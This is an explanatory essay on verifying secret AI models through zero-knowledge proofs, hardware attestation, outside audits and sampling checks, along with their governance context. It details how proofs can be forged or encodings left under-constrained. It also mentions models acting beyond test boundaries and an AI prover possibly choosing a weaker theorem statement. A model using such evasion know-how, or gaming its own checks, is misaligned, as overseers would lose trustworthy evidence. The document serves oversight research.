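Some safety requirements have an exact meaning and need little or no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted location. Tegmark and Omohundro want to start with well-specified problems such as computer security before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". For a secret model that recommends drug doses, the requirement could be that more severe kidney damage never raises the dose. Anyone could recognise a clear violation of each of these requirements.

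A safety requirement can be much easier to write for the system that uses a model than for the model itself. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of self-driving cars, nobody can define a pedestrian exactly in terms of camera pixels, but engineers can define what it means for the whole vehicle to drive safely. Similarly, a hospital could let a language model suggest doses to a pump that never delivers more than 12 units at once or 24 in a day. The proof would then concern the pump's control program, which may be a few hundred lines long, and would hold whatever doses the model suggested.

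The pump's manufacturer could publish that program, so nobody would need a zero-knowledge proof of it. The same is true of many simple limits that a separate device can enforce. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for exact requirements that refer to the secret weights, such as the rule about kidney damage or a chosen definition of fairness.

Even exact requirements cover only the dangers their writers thought of. A synthesiser with a list of banned sequences would still make a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list. One that accepts only approved sequences avoids this problem, but it blocks harmless research until someone approves the sequences it needs. Auditors are therefore still needed to look for unanticipated faults.

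### Who decides what to require

Because definitions of fairness conflict, it matters who writes the specification. If the lender does, it can look for a definition that its model already meets and prove that one. The proof would be correct, but rejected applicants might have chosen a different definition, and the proof gives them no more access to the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications should encode society's view of acceptable risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. They argue that explicit specifications help democratic oversight because outsiders can examine and challenge them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before selling a drug. In their version, society would agree on the standards and hardware would enforce them automatically.

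A drug reviewer can respond to a side effect that no rule mentions, but hardware that checks proofs will accept anything that meets the written standard. Automatic enforcement therefore makes mistakes in the standard more serious, so someone needs the authority to change the standard quickly and withdraw certificates based on the old version.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit public rule-making in one respect, because the provider can keep its weights secret while the specification is public. But the specification usually contains several kinds of decision. In the dosing example, a medical regulator could decide that 24 units is the highest acceptable level, and pharmacologists could estimate how quickly patients clear the drug. The limit of 12 units per dose follows from those two numbers, and the provider only has to prove that its model stays within it. If the provider chose all three numbers,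 it could set the highest acceptable level at 48 and prove a limit of 24 units per dose with the same mathematics.

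## Setup, encoding and code: what can fail in the proof system

Suppose a regulator has written a good specification and receives a valid proof that a committed model meets it. The proof supports that claim only if the proof system is sound (premise 1 of the argument from a proof to safety) and the encoded check matches the stated test (premise 2). In accepting these premises, the regulator relies on unproven mathematical assumptions, public parameters, an encoding, a hash function, a verification key and a checking program.

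### Hardness assumptions

Cryptographers can't prove outright that a practical system of this kind is sound, only that forging a proof would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve with realistic computing power. Some systems assume that certain calculations on elliptic curves are hard to reverse, but a large quantum computer could reverse them. FlashProve and Solberg's system use hash functions and assume mainly that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Known quantum attacks on hash functions are much weaker.

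Solberg puts the chance of error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. A prover that computed 2⁶⁴ hashes in search of a lucky one would then succeed with probability at most about 2⁻³⁹, or one in 550 billion. The 2⁻¹⁰³ figure includes a factor of 2³⁰ from a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes, which the prover has to solve before each attempt. The figure relies only on proven bounds on the underlying codes, whereas some systems get smaller proofs by relying on conjectures about them.

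If someone broke one of these assumptions, providers could forge new proofs. A regulator could still rely on proofs it had received and dated before the break, unless someone had secretly broken the assumption earlier. These assumptions are probably less likely to fail than anything else the regulator relies on.

### Trusted setup

In a typical trusted setup, the secret randomness is a single number τ, and the public parameters are 1, τ, τ², τ³ and so on, each disguised as a point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add disguised numbers, multiply them by known numbers, and test whether the product of two disguised numbers equals a third, but nobody can recover τ from them.

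The provider can commit to the toy weights (3, −2) by treating them as the polynomial f(t) = 3 − 2t and computing the disguised value of f(τ) from the published powers. (Real schemes add further randomness to hide the weights.) The model's output on an input (1, z) is f(z). To prove that this output is y, the provider divides f(t) − y by t − z. The division leaves no remainder exactly when f(z) = y. In that case the quotient q(t) is a polynomial too, and the provider can compute the disguised value of q(τ). The verifier then tests whether

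f(τ) − y = q(τ) × (τ − z).

Suppose τ is 5. The model's output on (1, 1) is 1, and the quotient is (2 − 2t)/(t − 1) = −2. The test becomes −7 − 1 = −2 × 4, which is correct. If the provider claims that the output is 9, the division leaves a remainder, so there is no polynomial from which to compute the disguised value. But a provider that knows τ needs only a number q for which −7 − 9 = q × 4. It can use −4, and the verifier will accept the false output.

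The verifier can't detect such a forgery by examining the proof. In many of these systems, the simulator used to establish the zero-knowledge property uses the same secret to produce convincing proofs without a witness, so forged proofs look exactly like honest ones.

A provider should therefore never generate the parameters alone. In a multi-party ceremony, several people generate them together:

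1. The first participant picks a secret number s₁ and publishes its disguised powers.
2. The second picks s₂ and multiplies the disguised first power by s₂, the second power by s₂², and so on. The parameters now contain the powers of s₁s₂.
3. Each later participant does the same with a new secret number. Everyone also publishes a short proof that they carried out their step correctly.
4. All participants delete their numbers.

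The final τ is the product of all the participants' secret numbers. If everyone except the second participant colludes, they know every factor of τ except that participant's number, s₂, which could be anything, so one participant who deletes their number is enough to protect the setup. The cryptocurrency Zcash had six participants in its first ceremony in 2016, and Ethereum's 2023 ceremony had more than 140,000 contributions. A regulator could take part itself and would then not have to trust anyone else to delete theirs.

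*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security flaws in zk-SNARKs, distinguishes setups that work for only one encoding from universal setups. Groth16, the system with the shortest proofs, needs new secret randomness for every encoding, so a provider that changed its model's architecture would have to hold another setup ceremony. Plonk's setup is universal, so the same parameters can be used for any encoding up to a certain size.

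Systems that need no secret are called transparent. They include hash-based systems and Wang's. Their proofs are usually larger and take longer to check. A Groth16 proof is a few hundred bytes, compared with about 19 MB for FlashProve and 135 MiB for one of Solberg's proofs of 4,096 tokens.

Some projects shorten a transparent proof by using Groth16 to prove that they have checked it. Chaliasos and colleagues point out that this brings back the trusted setup, because the combined system is only as secure as its weakest component. If a provider advertises a transparent system and delivers a short proof, the customer should ask which system produced the final proof.

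Even a perfect setup protects only against forged proofs. It does not make a certificate any less misleading if the test set was leaked or the specification is bad.

### The flaw in Zcash's parameters

A setup can fail even if every participant behaves honestly, as it did for the cryptocurrency Zcash. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered a flaw in the proof system it had used since its launch. The published setup procedure generated some values that the prover didn't need, and a dishonest prover could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into an accepted proof of a different one, and so create counterfeit coins.

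A forger wouldn't have needed the secret randomness, because the extra values were in the ceremony's transcript. The procedure came from a well-known academic paper, and the experts who reviewed it missed the flaw. Zcash removed the flaw with an upgrade in October 2018, two years after the launch, and the company disclosed it in February 2019. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but private payments hide their amounts, so counterfeiting would have been hard to detect.

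A forged safety certificate would be similarly hard to notice. The weights are secret, so outsiders could examine only the model's behaviour, and a model with a rare but serious fault can behave well for a long time.

### A missing equation

Encodings can fail in a simpler way. Suppose the provider wants to prove how many errors its dosing model makes on a fixed set of patients. For patient i, let dᵢ be the difference between the model's dose and the doctor's, and let bᵢ be an error flag, which should be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The encoding contains these equations:

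- dᵢ × (1 − bᵢ) = 0 for every patient
- bᵢ × bᵢ = bᵢ for every patient
- b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = E, where E is the reported number of errors

The first equation forces the flag to be 1 whenever the dose is wrong. The second allows only 0 and 1, because no other number equals its own square.

In the earlier example with four patients, only the last dose is wrong, so an honest provider sets the flags to 0, 0, 0 and 1 and reports one error. If the developer forgot the second equation, the provider can hide that error. The model is right about the first patient, so d₁ is 0 and the first equation holds for any value of b₁. The provider sets b₁ to −1, the flags add up to −1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 0, and the provider has a valid proof of a perfect score. With 10,000 patients and 3,000 errors, setting the flag of one correctly dosed patient to −3,000 would also bring the total to 0.

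An encoding that accepts more witnesses than its developer intended is called under-constrained. The proof system still works correctly, since the flags satisfy every equation it checks. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the provider's own software always sets the flags to 0 or 1 and so gives the right answer. To find the problem, a tester has to try flags set to other values.

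Encodings can also fail because a model is large. Solberg uses lookup tables, and proves that every looked-up value is in its table by counting how often each value occurs. The proof keeps only the remainder of each count after division by the prime p, so a value that isn't in the table but occurs exactly p times counts as zero, and the check still passes. A small network has too few lookups for this to happen. But for a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's model with 32 billion weights needs about 700 billion lookups, and p is only about 2 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, which is smaller than p, and counts each group separately. A developer who copied a lookup method from a smaller system without this step would create an unsound proof system.

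### How common these errors are

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 flaws that developers and auditors had reported between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in encodings, 23 in the software that produces and checks proofs, 13 in the applications around it, and 6 in the compilers that turn a program into equations. In 124 cases, the flaw could let a false statement pass verification, while only three flaws threatened the secrecy of the witness.

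The flaws in encodings had these causes:

| Cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The developer translated the intended logic into the wrong equations | 34 |
| The encoding didn't restrict an input | 25 |
| The software computed a value, but no equation fixed it | 14 |
| The developer reused a component without the conditions it needs | 9 |
| Numbers wrapped around in the finite field | 8 |
| The design was faulty | 4 |
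| Other | 5 |

Of the 99, 95 left the encoding under-constrained. The missing equation for the error flags would belong in the third row.

These figures aren't failure rates, because the survey doesn't include the number of correct encodings and reviewers may have missed harder-to-find flaws. But 75 of the 107 audit reports that Chaliasos and colleagues examined described flaws specific to zk-SNARKs. The 95% chance of being true that we assigned to each of premises 1 and 2 in the earlier example therefore seems high for a new system that no independent expert has audited.

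Most of the flaws came from blockchain projects, where rewards for reporting a flaw have reached $500,000. Proof systems for AI models are newer and have probably had much less scrutiny. As of 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a zk-SNARK, but they note that the privacy of these systems can make an attack hard to detect.

Developers can avoid writing equations by hand by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which encodes a whole processor so that they can write an ordinary program and prove that it ran correctly. An error in the shared encoding affects every program. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in such machines. The machines' developers confirmed and repaired all of them. Pico, OpenVM and Risc0 each had a flaw involving register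 zero, which must always contain 0 on this type of processor. Judging by its label, one of Pico's flaws concerned a number that had to be 0 or 1, as in the example above. Some of the 14 may only make an honest prover crash.

In the same research, the search tool found 25 of 37 known flaws over five runs, so a clean result from such a tool is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Compilers can also omit equations. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a tool that runs a compiled program with deliberately false witnesses and looks for any that satisfy the equations. The soundness flaws it found this way were under-constrained encodings, and most of them lacked an equation rather than containing a wrong one. An auditor who reads only the source program can miss such a flaw, because the source may be correct.

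Auditors still do most of this work by hand. Chaliasos and colleagues found that specialised tools contributed to only 5 of the 75 audits. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), which examined six automated tools and drew on 48 practitioners, concludes that the tools find some local errors but fewer in whole projects.

### Challenges that the prover can predict

In the Fiat-Shamir step, the prover computes its own challenges by hashing what it has committed to so far. A common mistake is to leave something out of the hash.

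The first section's check on two outputs of the toy model requires the claimed outputs y₁ and y₂ to satisfy y₁ + y₂z = 10 − z for a random z. The true outputs are 10 and −1. If the hash that produces z covers the weights and the inputs but not the claimed outputs, the provider learns z before choosing what to claim. If z is 5, for example, the right side is 5, and the provider can claim the false outputs 0 and 1, since 0 + 1 × 5 = 5.

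Standard implementations of Plonk had a flaw of this kind, known as Frozen Heart. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute it to incomplete descriptions in the original papers, so even careful developers who followed the papers could make the mistake.

Even a correct implementation replaces random challenges with the output of a fixed public hash function. Security proofs usually treat this function as perfectly random, and the error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Solberg's system depends on that simplification. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that for any hash function used in one standard type of proof system, someone can construct a computation for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement.

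The attack needs a computation specially constructed to evaluate the hash function. One defence is to permit only computations too simple to evaluate it. Another is to add to the hash's input a random number that nobody knew when the developer fixed the encoding, which blocks the most practical versions of the attack. Arnon and Yogev proposed a modified Fiat-Shamir step that also makes the prover solve a new kind of puzzle.

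For AI models, a verifier can require a standard architecture with a public encoding, so the provider can't design a computation around the hash function. An auditor that doesn't need to convince anyone else can avoid the problem altogether by sending its own random challenges.

### The verification key

In many proof systems, the setup turns the encoding into a proving key for the provider and a verification key for everyone else. The verification key is a short summary of the equations, and the verifier never sees the equations themselves. The checking program takes the verification key, the statement and the proof, and outputs yes or no.

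The verifier therefore needs to know which equations its key represents. A provider could publish the full encoding of the error count but distribute a key it made without the equation for the flags. Its false proof of a perfect score would pass, and a reviewer who read the published encoding would find nothing wrong. Someone can catch this by recomputing the key. According to Chaliasos and colleagues, the keys are derived deterministically from the parameters and the encoding, so anyone with the same compiler should get the same key. In systems such as Groth16, the reviewer also has to check the record of the ceremony for that encoding.

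Like the commitment to the weights, the key has to come from someone the verifier trusts. A regulator could publish both with the certificate.

Repairing an under-constrained encoding changes the equations and therefore the verification key. The old key still accepts false proofs, so the regulator has to withdraw it and ask every provider that used it for new proofs. This includes providers the regulator believes to be honest, because a proof doesn't show whether the provider exploited the flaw. Replacing a certificate based on 10,000 test cases could take another day or more of proving.

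### The checking program

A correct key doesn't help if the program that uses it is faulty. In the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, 16 of the 23 flaws in proving and checking software were in the verifier. Of the 13 flaws in surrounding applications, 10 came from not checking data before passing it on.

Suppose the proof system for the toy model works with remainders modulo 97, and the provider submits a valid proof that the dose for some patient is 10 units. Someone then changes the number in the statement from 10 to 107. If the application doesn't reject numbers above 96, the proof system reduces 107 to 10 and accepts the proof. A nurse then sees a certified dose of 107 units.

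Users of high-value systems can ask for proofs from two independently written proof systems and accept a result only when both agree. A forger would then need to find a flaw in each. Chaliasos and colleagues note that this makes the system safer but less available, since a disagreement can stop it until someone resolves the conflict. It also requires generating a second proof, and may not help if both teams worked from the same faulty description.

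### Machine-checked proofs

Tests can cover only some of the false proofs that a dishonest provider might try. Formal verification is meant to cover all of them with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. Many projects that do this use Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them.

The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a verifier in Lean, and Help Net Security reports a Lean proof that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The Lean verifier is slow and serves as a reference. The fast C++ verifier for everyday use has no such guarantee, but Infobae notes that the two agreed in every test.

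That agreement is good evidence that the C++ program handles ordinary proofs correctly, but weaker evidence that it would reject a malicious proof designed to exploit a difference between the two programs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. A company under those requirements might have a strong reason to look for such a difference. A regulator could use the C++ verifier for routine checks and the Lean verifier for the few proofs on which an important decision depends.

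FlashProve's prover is not formally verified, so a bug in it could leak information about the weights through a proof that passes every check. Soundness doesn't depend on the prover, because a correct verifier rejects false statements no matter what software produced the proof. The lack of a verified prover is therefore mainly a risk to the provider.

Other projects verify the encoding. One described on Reservoir (Lean's package index) covers SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine for RISC-V processors. It proves that any values satisfying SP1's equations for an instruction give the result the official RISC-V specification requires. Such a theorem rules out the under-constrained encodings that make up most of the survey's list. A neural network's encoding is harder to verify in one respect, because the network rarely has an official specification. The closest thing is usually the program that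 runs it, whose floating-point results can vary between machines.

It is also becoming easier to prove that fast code correctly implements a verified protocol. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate production cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems write proofs that it is correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A similar effort could probably cover FlashProve's C++ verifier. But the choice of theorem matters, because proving that the verifier never misuses its memory, for example, would not show that it accepts only valid proofs.

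*ZKP Security Tools and Verification* finds that formal verification in this field has so far mostly covered isolated claims about equations rather than whole systems.

### What a person still has to read

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so people don't have to read the proofs themselves. This lets Klaus and colleagues use proofs written by AI without trusting the AI. Lean has had bugs (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Hindustan Times), but a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Slides by Lean (2026) list independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

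People still have to read the theorem's statement. Suppose a developer proves in Lean that whenever the verifier accepts, the sum of the error flags is at most the limit. The theorem is true, and Lean's kernel will accept its proof, even if the encoding lacks the equation that restricts each flag to 0 or 1. Only a reader who checks the definition of "error flag" will notice that the sum may not be the number of errors.

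Checking what a theorem states can be harder for a proof system than in pure mathematics. A Hindustan Times article describes a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with about 17 million lines of code. Mathematicians have understood that hypothesis for more than a century, so they can check a short statement and let the kernel check the rest. A soundness theorem for a proof system depends on definitions of the protocol, the model, the commitment and the attacker, many of which the system's developers wrote only recently.

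AI systems now write some of these statements too. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, two versions of Claude wrote the theorem statements, key definitions and most of the proofs for a cryptographic protocol. An AI system that writes both the Statement and the proof can make its task easier by choosing a weaker statement, perhaps by accident. FlashProve's team also had help from Claude, and Infobae reports that for this reason the team included statements that people can audit. The repository contains an interactive visualiser to help people do this.

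The reader also has to check what the proof assumes. Lean accepts axioms without proof, and if an axiom is false, the theorems that depend on it may be false too. The Ethereum Foundation's review of another set of Lean proofs about SP1 lists four explicit axioms. One states that a particular processor interface is switched off, and a reader who knows the machine has to judge whether that is true in use.

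Song makes this easier by labelling each technical claim in FlashProve-Next as machine-checked, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open. The Lean part has 696 definitions and theorems without gaps, but it leaves out some claims, such as the zero-knowledge argument for the newest version of the prover, which is still open.

Finally, someone has to compare the Lean version with the paper and with the code that runs, because FlashProve doesn't guarantee that the three agree. If the Lean protocol hashes a value that the C++ program leaves out of its hash, the theorem is correct but the program may accept forged proofs. A reader would also have to confirm that the integer function in the theorem is the model the provider claims to have committed to, including its rounding rules.

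Very few customers could do any of this, and many regulators would have to hire someone who can. But this work doesn't require access to the secret weights, so any expert can repeat it and publish the result. One careful review can then serve everyone who uses the proof system, until a developer changes the encoding or the code.

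## Secure hardware and outside auditors compared with proofs

Few customers can review a proof system themselves, so most would have to take an expert's word that it is sound. Instead, they could trust a chip maker to report what a server is running, or an auditor to inspect the model in person. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Whom or what the verifier trusts | What it can show | Main cost |
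|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the encoding and the checking program | An exact statement about the committed weights | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference for FlashProve |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever has physical access to the server | Which software the server started | Suitable chips and a secure building |
| Outside auditor | The auditor's skill, independence and discretion | Anything the auditor thinks to look for | Months of expert work and a risk of leaks |

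### How hardware attestation works

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a design, developed with the security company Pattern Labs, in which only approved software can decrypt model weights and customers' prompts. That software is a small program called the loader. It decrypts data, passes it to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. The design works as follows:

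1. The weights and prompts stay encrypted until they reach a program with permission to read them.
2. When the loader's server starts, a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) hashes each piece of software in turn and combines the hashes into one value.
3. The TPM signs a report containing this value, and the server sends the report to a keyserver.
4. The keyserver compares the value with the one for the approved software. If they match, it releases the decryption keys.
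5. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it.

Suppose the server starts its firmware F, then an operating system O, then the loader L. The TPM computes h₁ = Hash(F), h₂ = Hash(h₁, O) and h₃ = Hash(h₂, L). Changing any of the three programs changes h₃. Anyone could copy h₃, so the signature is needed to show that it came from a real TPM. The keyserver should send a fresh random number for the TPM to include in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

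Anthropic aims to protect its weights from theft and keep prompts private, but the same method could link answers to a certified model. The loader would check the decrypted weights against the public commitment and sign each reply. Customers could check the signature in a fraction of a second, compared with about 17 seconds for a FlashProve proof.

Attestation also avoids the difficulties that current proofs have with floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and long conversations, because it covers the program as deployed. It can cover filters too, and Anthropic suggests that the loader might one day require a safety classifier's signature before running the model.

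An auditor could also use attested hardware to keep its test cases secret. The auditor would encrypt the cases and send them to an approved program that runs the committed model and releases only the score. Unlike with a zero-knowledge proof, the provider wouldn't see the cases, so the auditor could reuse them. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined on audits that keep both the developer's model and the auditor's tests private.

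However, the hash only identifies a program. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash. The TPM in this design measures the software as it starts, so the report may not reveal an attack that exploits a bug in the loader later.

### Trust in the chip and the building

An attestation is reliable only if the key that signs it stays secret. Anyone who obtains a copy can sign false reports, much as anyone who keeps the secret from a trusted setup can forge proofs. The verifier therefore has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the way they manage keys.

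Secure hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated such attacks on the secure-computing features of widely used server processors. These attacks concern a regulator more than an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and dishonest employees at the cloud company. The regulator is checking the provider itself, which may own the building and have plenty of time to open the server.

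Anthropic relies on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates programs sharing a machine. This is reasonable for a company protecting its own weights. A regulator would need a compute provider that is independent of the AI company, or enclosures that record any attempt to open them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, reports from chips in an adversary's data centre are not enough on their own against a nation state.

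The regulator also has to know who runs the keyserver, because the keyserver determines which software counts as trusted. If the AI company runs it, the company could approve a second loader that serves a different model. Anthropic is exploring having other parties check the code and run independent keyservers.

Attestation isn't yet a standard feature of AI services. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined May 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none offered attested inference through its public interface, although Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support it. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current implementations are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

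### What an auditor can find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal values, and lets the auditor retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation, source code and the results of the company's own tests.

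An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also take a model that refuses dangerous requests, retrain it on a few examples, and see whether the dangerous knowledge comes back. A certificate for the refusals would not show whether the model still has that knowledge, which matters if the weights leak or customers can retrain the model.

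Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of flattery. A white-box auditor can also train a small classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal values. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers.

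A provider could encode any of these tests and prove the result, but someone has to think of the test first. Suppose an auditor reads the training notes for the dosing model and notices that the hospital left out patients who died within a day, because their records were incomplete. The auditor asks a doctor about this, then tests the model on severely ill patients and finds that it recommends dangerous doses. If the regulator's specification didn't mention incomplete records or this group of patients, every required proof could still have passed.

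Audits have found problems of this sort. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, question design and framing. No proof about the model's weights would have exposed this weakness, because it was in the report's argument. For a 2025 pilot review, METR had access to unpublished documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

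An auditor can also examine the systems around a model. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Other evaluators have less access, and those in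 the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. FlashProve hides the weights but reveals the architecture. If Anthropic used it for its own models, it would have to show every verifier the architecture, which it currently withholds from METR. A company may therefore find an auditor less intrusive than a proof in this respect.

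OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

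### Mistakes, conflicts of interest and leaks

Auditors can miss faults, and their tests can cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the test set-ups at two outside testing partners had let models act beyond the intended boundaries.

Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. The companies choose their evaluators, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first one Anthropic named, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with the company. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A valid proof, by contrast, is equally convincing whoever paid for it, though a provider that chooses what to prove can still choose something easy.

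The third problem is leaks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards:

- The auditor can send its tests through an interface that runs them without releasing the weights.
- It can work in a secure room at the company.
- Contracts and professional rules can penalise disclosure, as they do in financial auditing.

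The interface has to restrict what it returns. Casper and colleagues warn that products of weights and internal values may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. They still think these safeguards can reduce the risk to about the level that employees already pose. Employees may even be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know, because AI companies recruit from each other.

An auditor also needs evidence that customers get the model it tested. A provider could show the auditor a fair model and give customers a biased one, which is known as fairwashing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor and customers get the same model.

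### A cheaper check by random sampling

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect a substituted model that takes much less computation. The provider commits to its weights in advance and, for each request, to a record of every unit's value. The verifier picks a random output unit and checks that its value follows from the committed weights and the recorded values that feed into it. It then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the original input.

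The two-unit network from the section on regions shows how this works. For the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − 1) = 0, and the output is h₁ − h₂ − 0.2 = 0.3. A dishonest provider could record h₁ as 1 and claim an output of 0.8. The check on the output passes, since 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The verifier then picks h₁ or h₂ at random to check, and finds the false value only if it picks h₁.

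Anchuri and colleagues compared their protocol with zkLLM on the same computer, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights:

| | Sampling protocol | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Main work for the prover | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record | 388.3 seconds to generate the proof |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Verification | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

The prover's main step is about 67,000 times as fast, but the guarantee is much weaker. The guarantee depends on an extra assumption, called trace separation, that when two models give clearly different outputs, their internal values also differ clearly. It also depends on the path test detecting that difference. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the chance of missing a substituted model is at most the chance that trace separation fails plus the chance that the test misses a clear difference.

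This theorem covers a provider that runs another model and honestly records that model's values. The evidence for its assumptions is experimental. For language models, Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 25 token sequences and found measurable differences on every path they tested. The differences produced by a compressed copy of the same model would probably be harder to distinguish from rounding errors in an honest run.

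A provider could also falsify the record. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge such a record for Llama 2 by gradually adjusting the internal values, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. But they tested only particular attacks, and security against every possible attack on a language model remains an open problem.

The toy example suggests that a provider could evade detection more easily by changing only one unit in a layer of 4,096. Each path would then have a 1 in 4,096 chance of revealing the change, so the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. At 3.4 MB each, these paths would take up about 42 GB unless they shared data.

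Fines can compensate for a low detection rate if the provider only wants to save money. If cheating saves one cent per reply and every reply gets one check, a fine of more than $41 per detected case removes the expected profit. Fines are less effective at enforcing a safety rule, because a provider might value a single altered answer at far more than the fine.

The protocol isn't zero-knowledge either, because each check reveals some of the weights. Repeated audits would gradually expose the model, so for now the protocol suits open models better than secret ones.

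Anchuri and colleagues also describe a check that uses two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, the verifier repeatedly halves the part of the computation in dispute until a single step remains, then checks that step itself. A dispute over a billion steps would take about 30 rounds. But both servers need the weights, so the provider would have to trust another company with its model.

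### Proofs in governance plans and law

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 methods for overseeing AI services. Hardware attestation is rated "near-term" (roughly two to three years away), while zero-knowledge proofs of inference are rated "requires R&D" (roughly five to ten years away). Ansari gives the proofs the lower rating because no major provider offers them, they have been demonstrated only for small models, and proving costs far too much for commercial use.

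This assessment appeared in September 2026, less than two months before FlashProve proved answers from a model with 400 billion weights. Demonstrations are no longer limited to small models, so the rating now looks somewhat pessimistic. But the objection about cost still applies to proving every answer a service gives.

Ansari also separates ordinary reports of test results, which providers already produce, from results that outsiders can verify cryptographically. The verifiable results are also rated "requires R&D". The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed on five.

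Plans for international agreements rely more on hardware and people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
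- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

None of these layers is built around zero-knowledge proofs. Baker and colleagues want states to verify both that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Proofs could help with the first task, for example by showing that a declared model passed a required test. They would help little with the second, because a country can prove everything about its declared models and still have a secret data centre. Power measurements, informants or satellite images are more likely to reveal one.

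No law in force appears to require zero-knowledge proofs about AI models or to name them as acceptable evidence, but the available survey is narrow. Ansari compared the training-compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and a non-binding UK code. None of them attaches duties to inference. The survey doesn't cover sector rules, such as those for medicine or banking.

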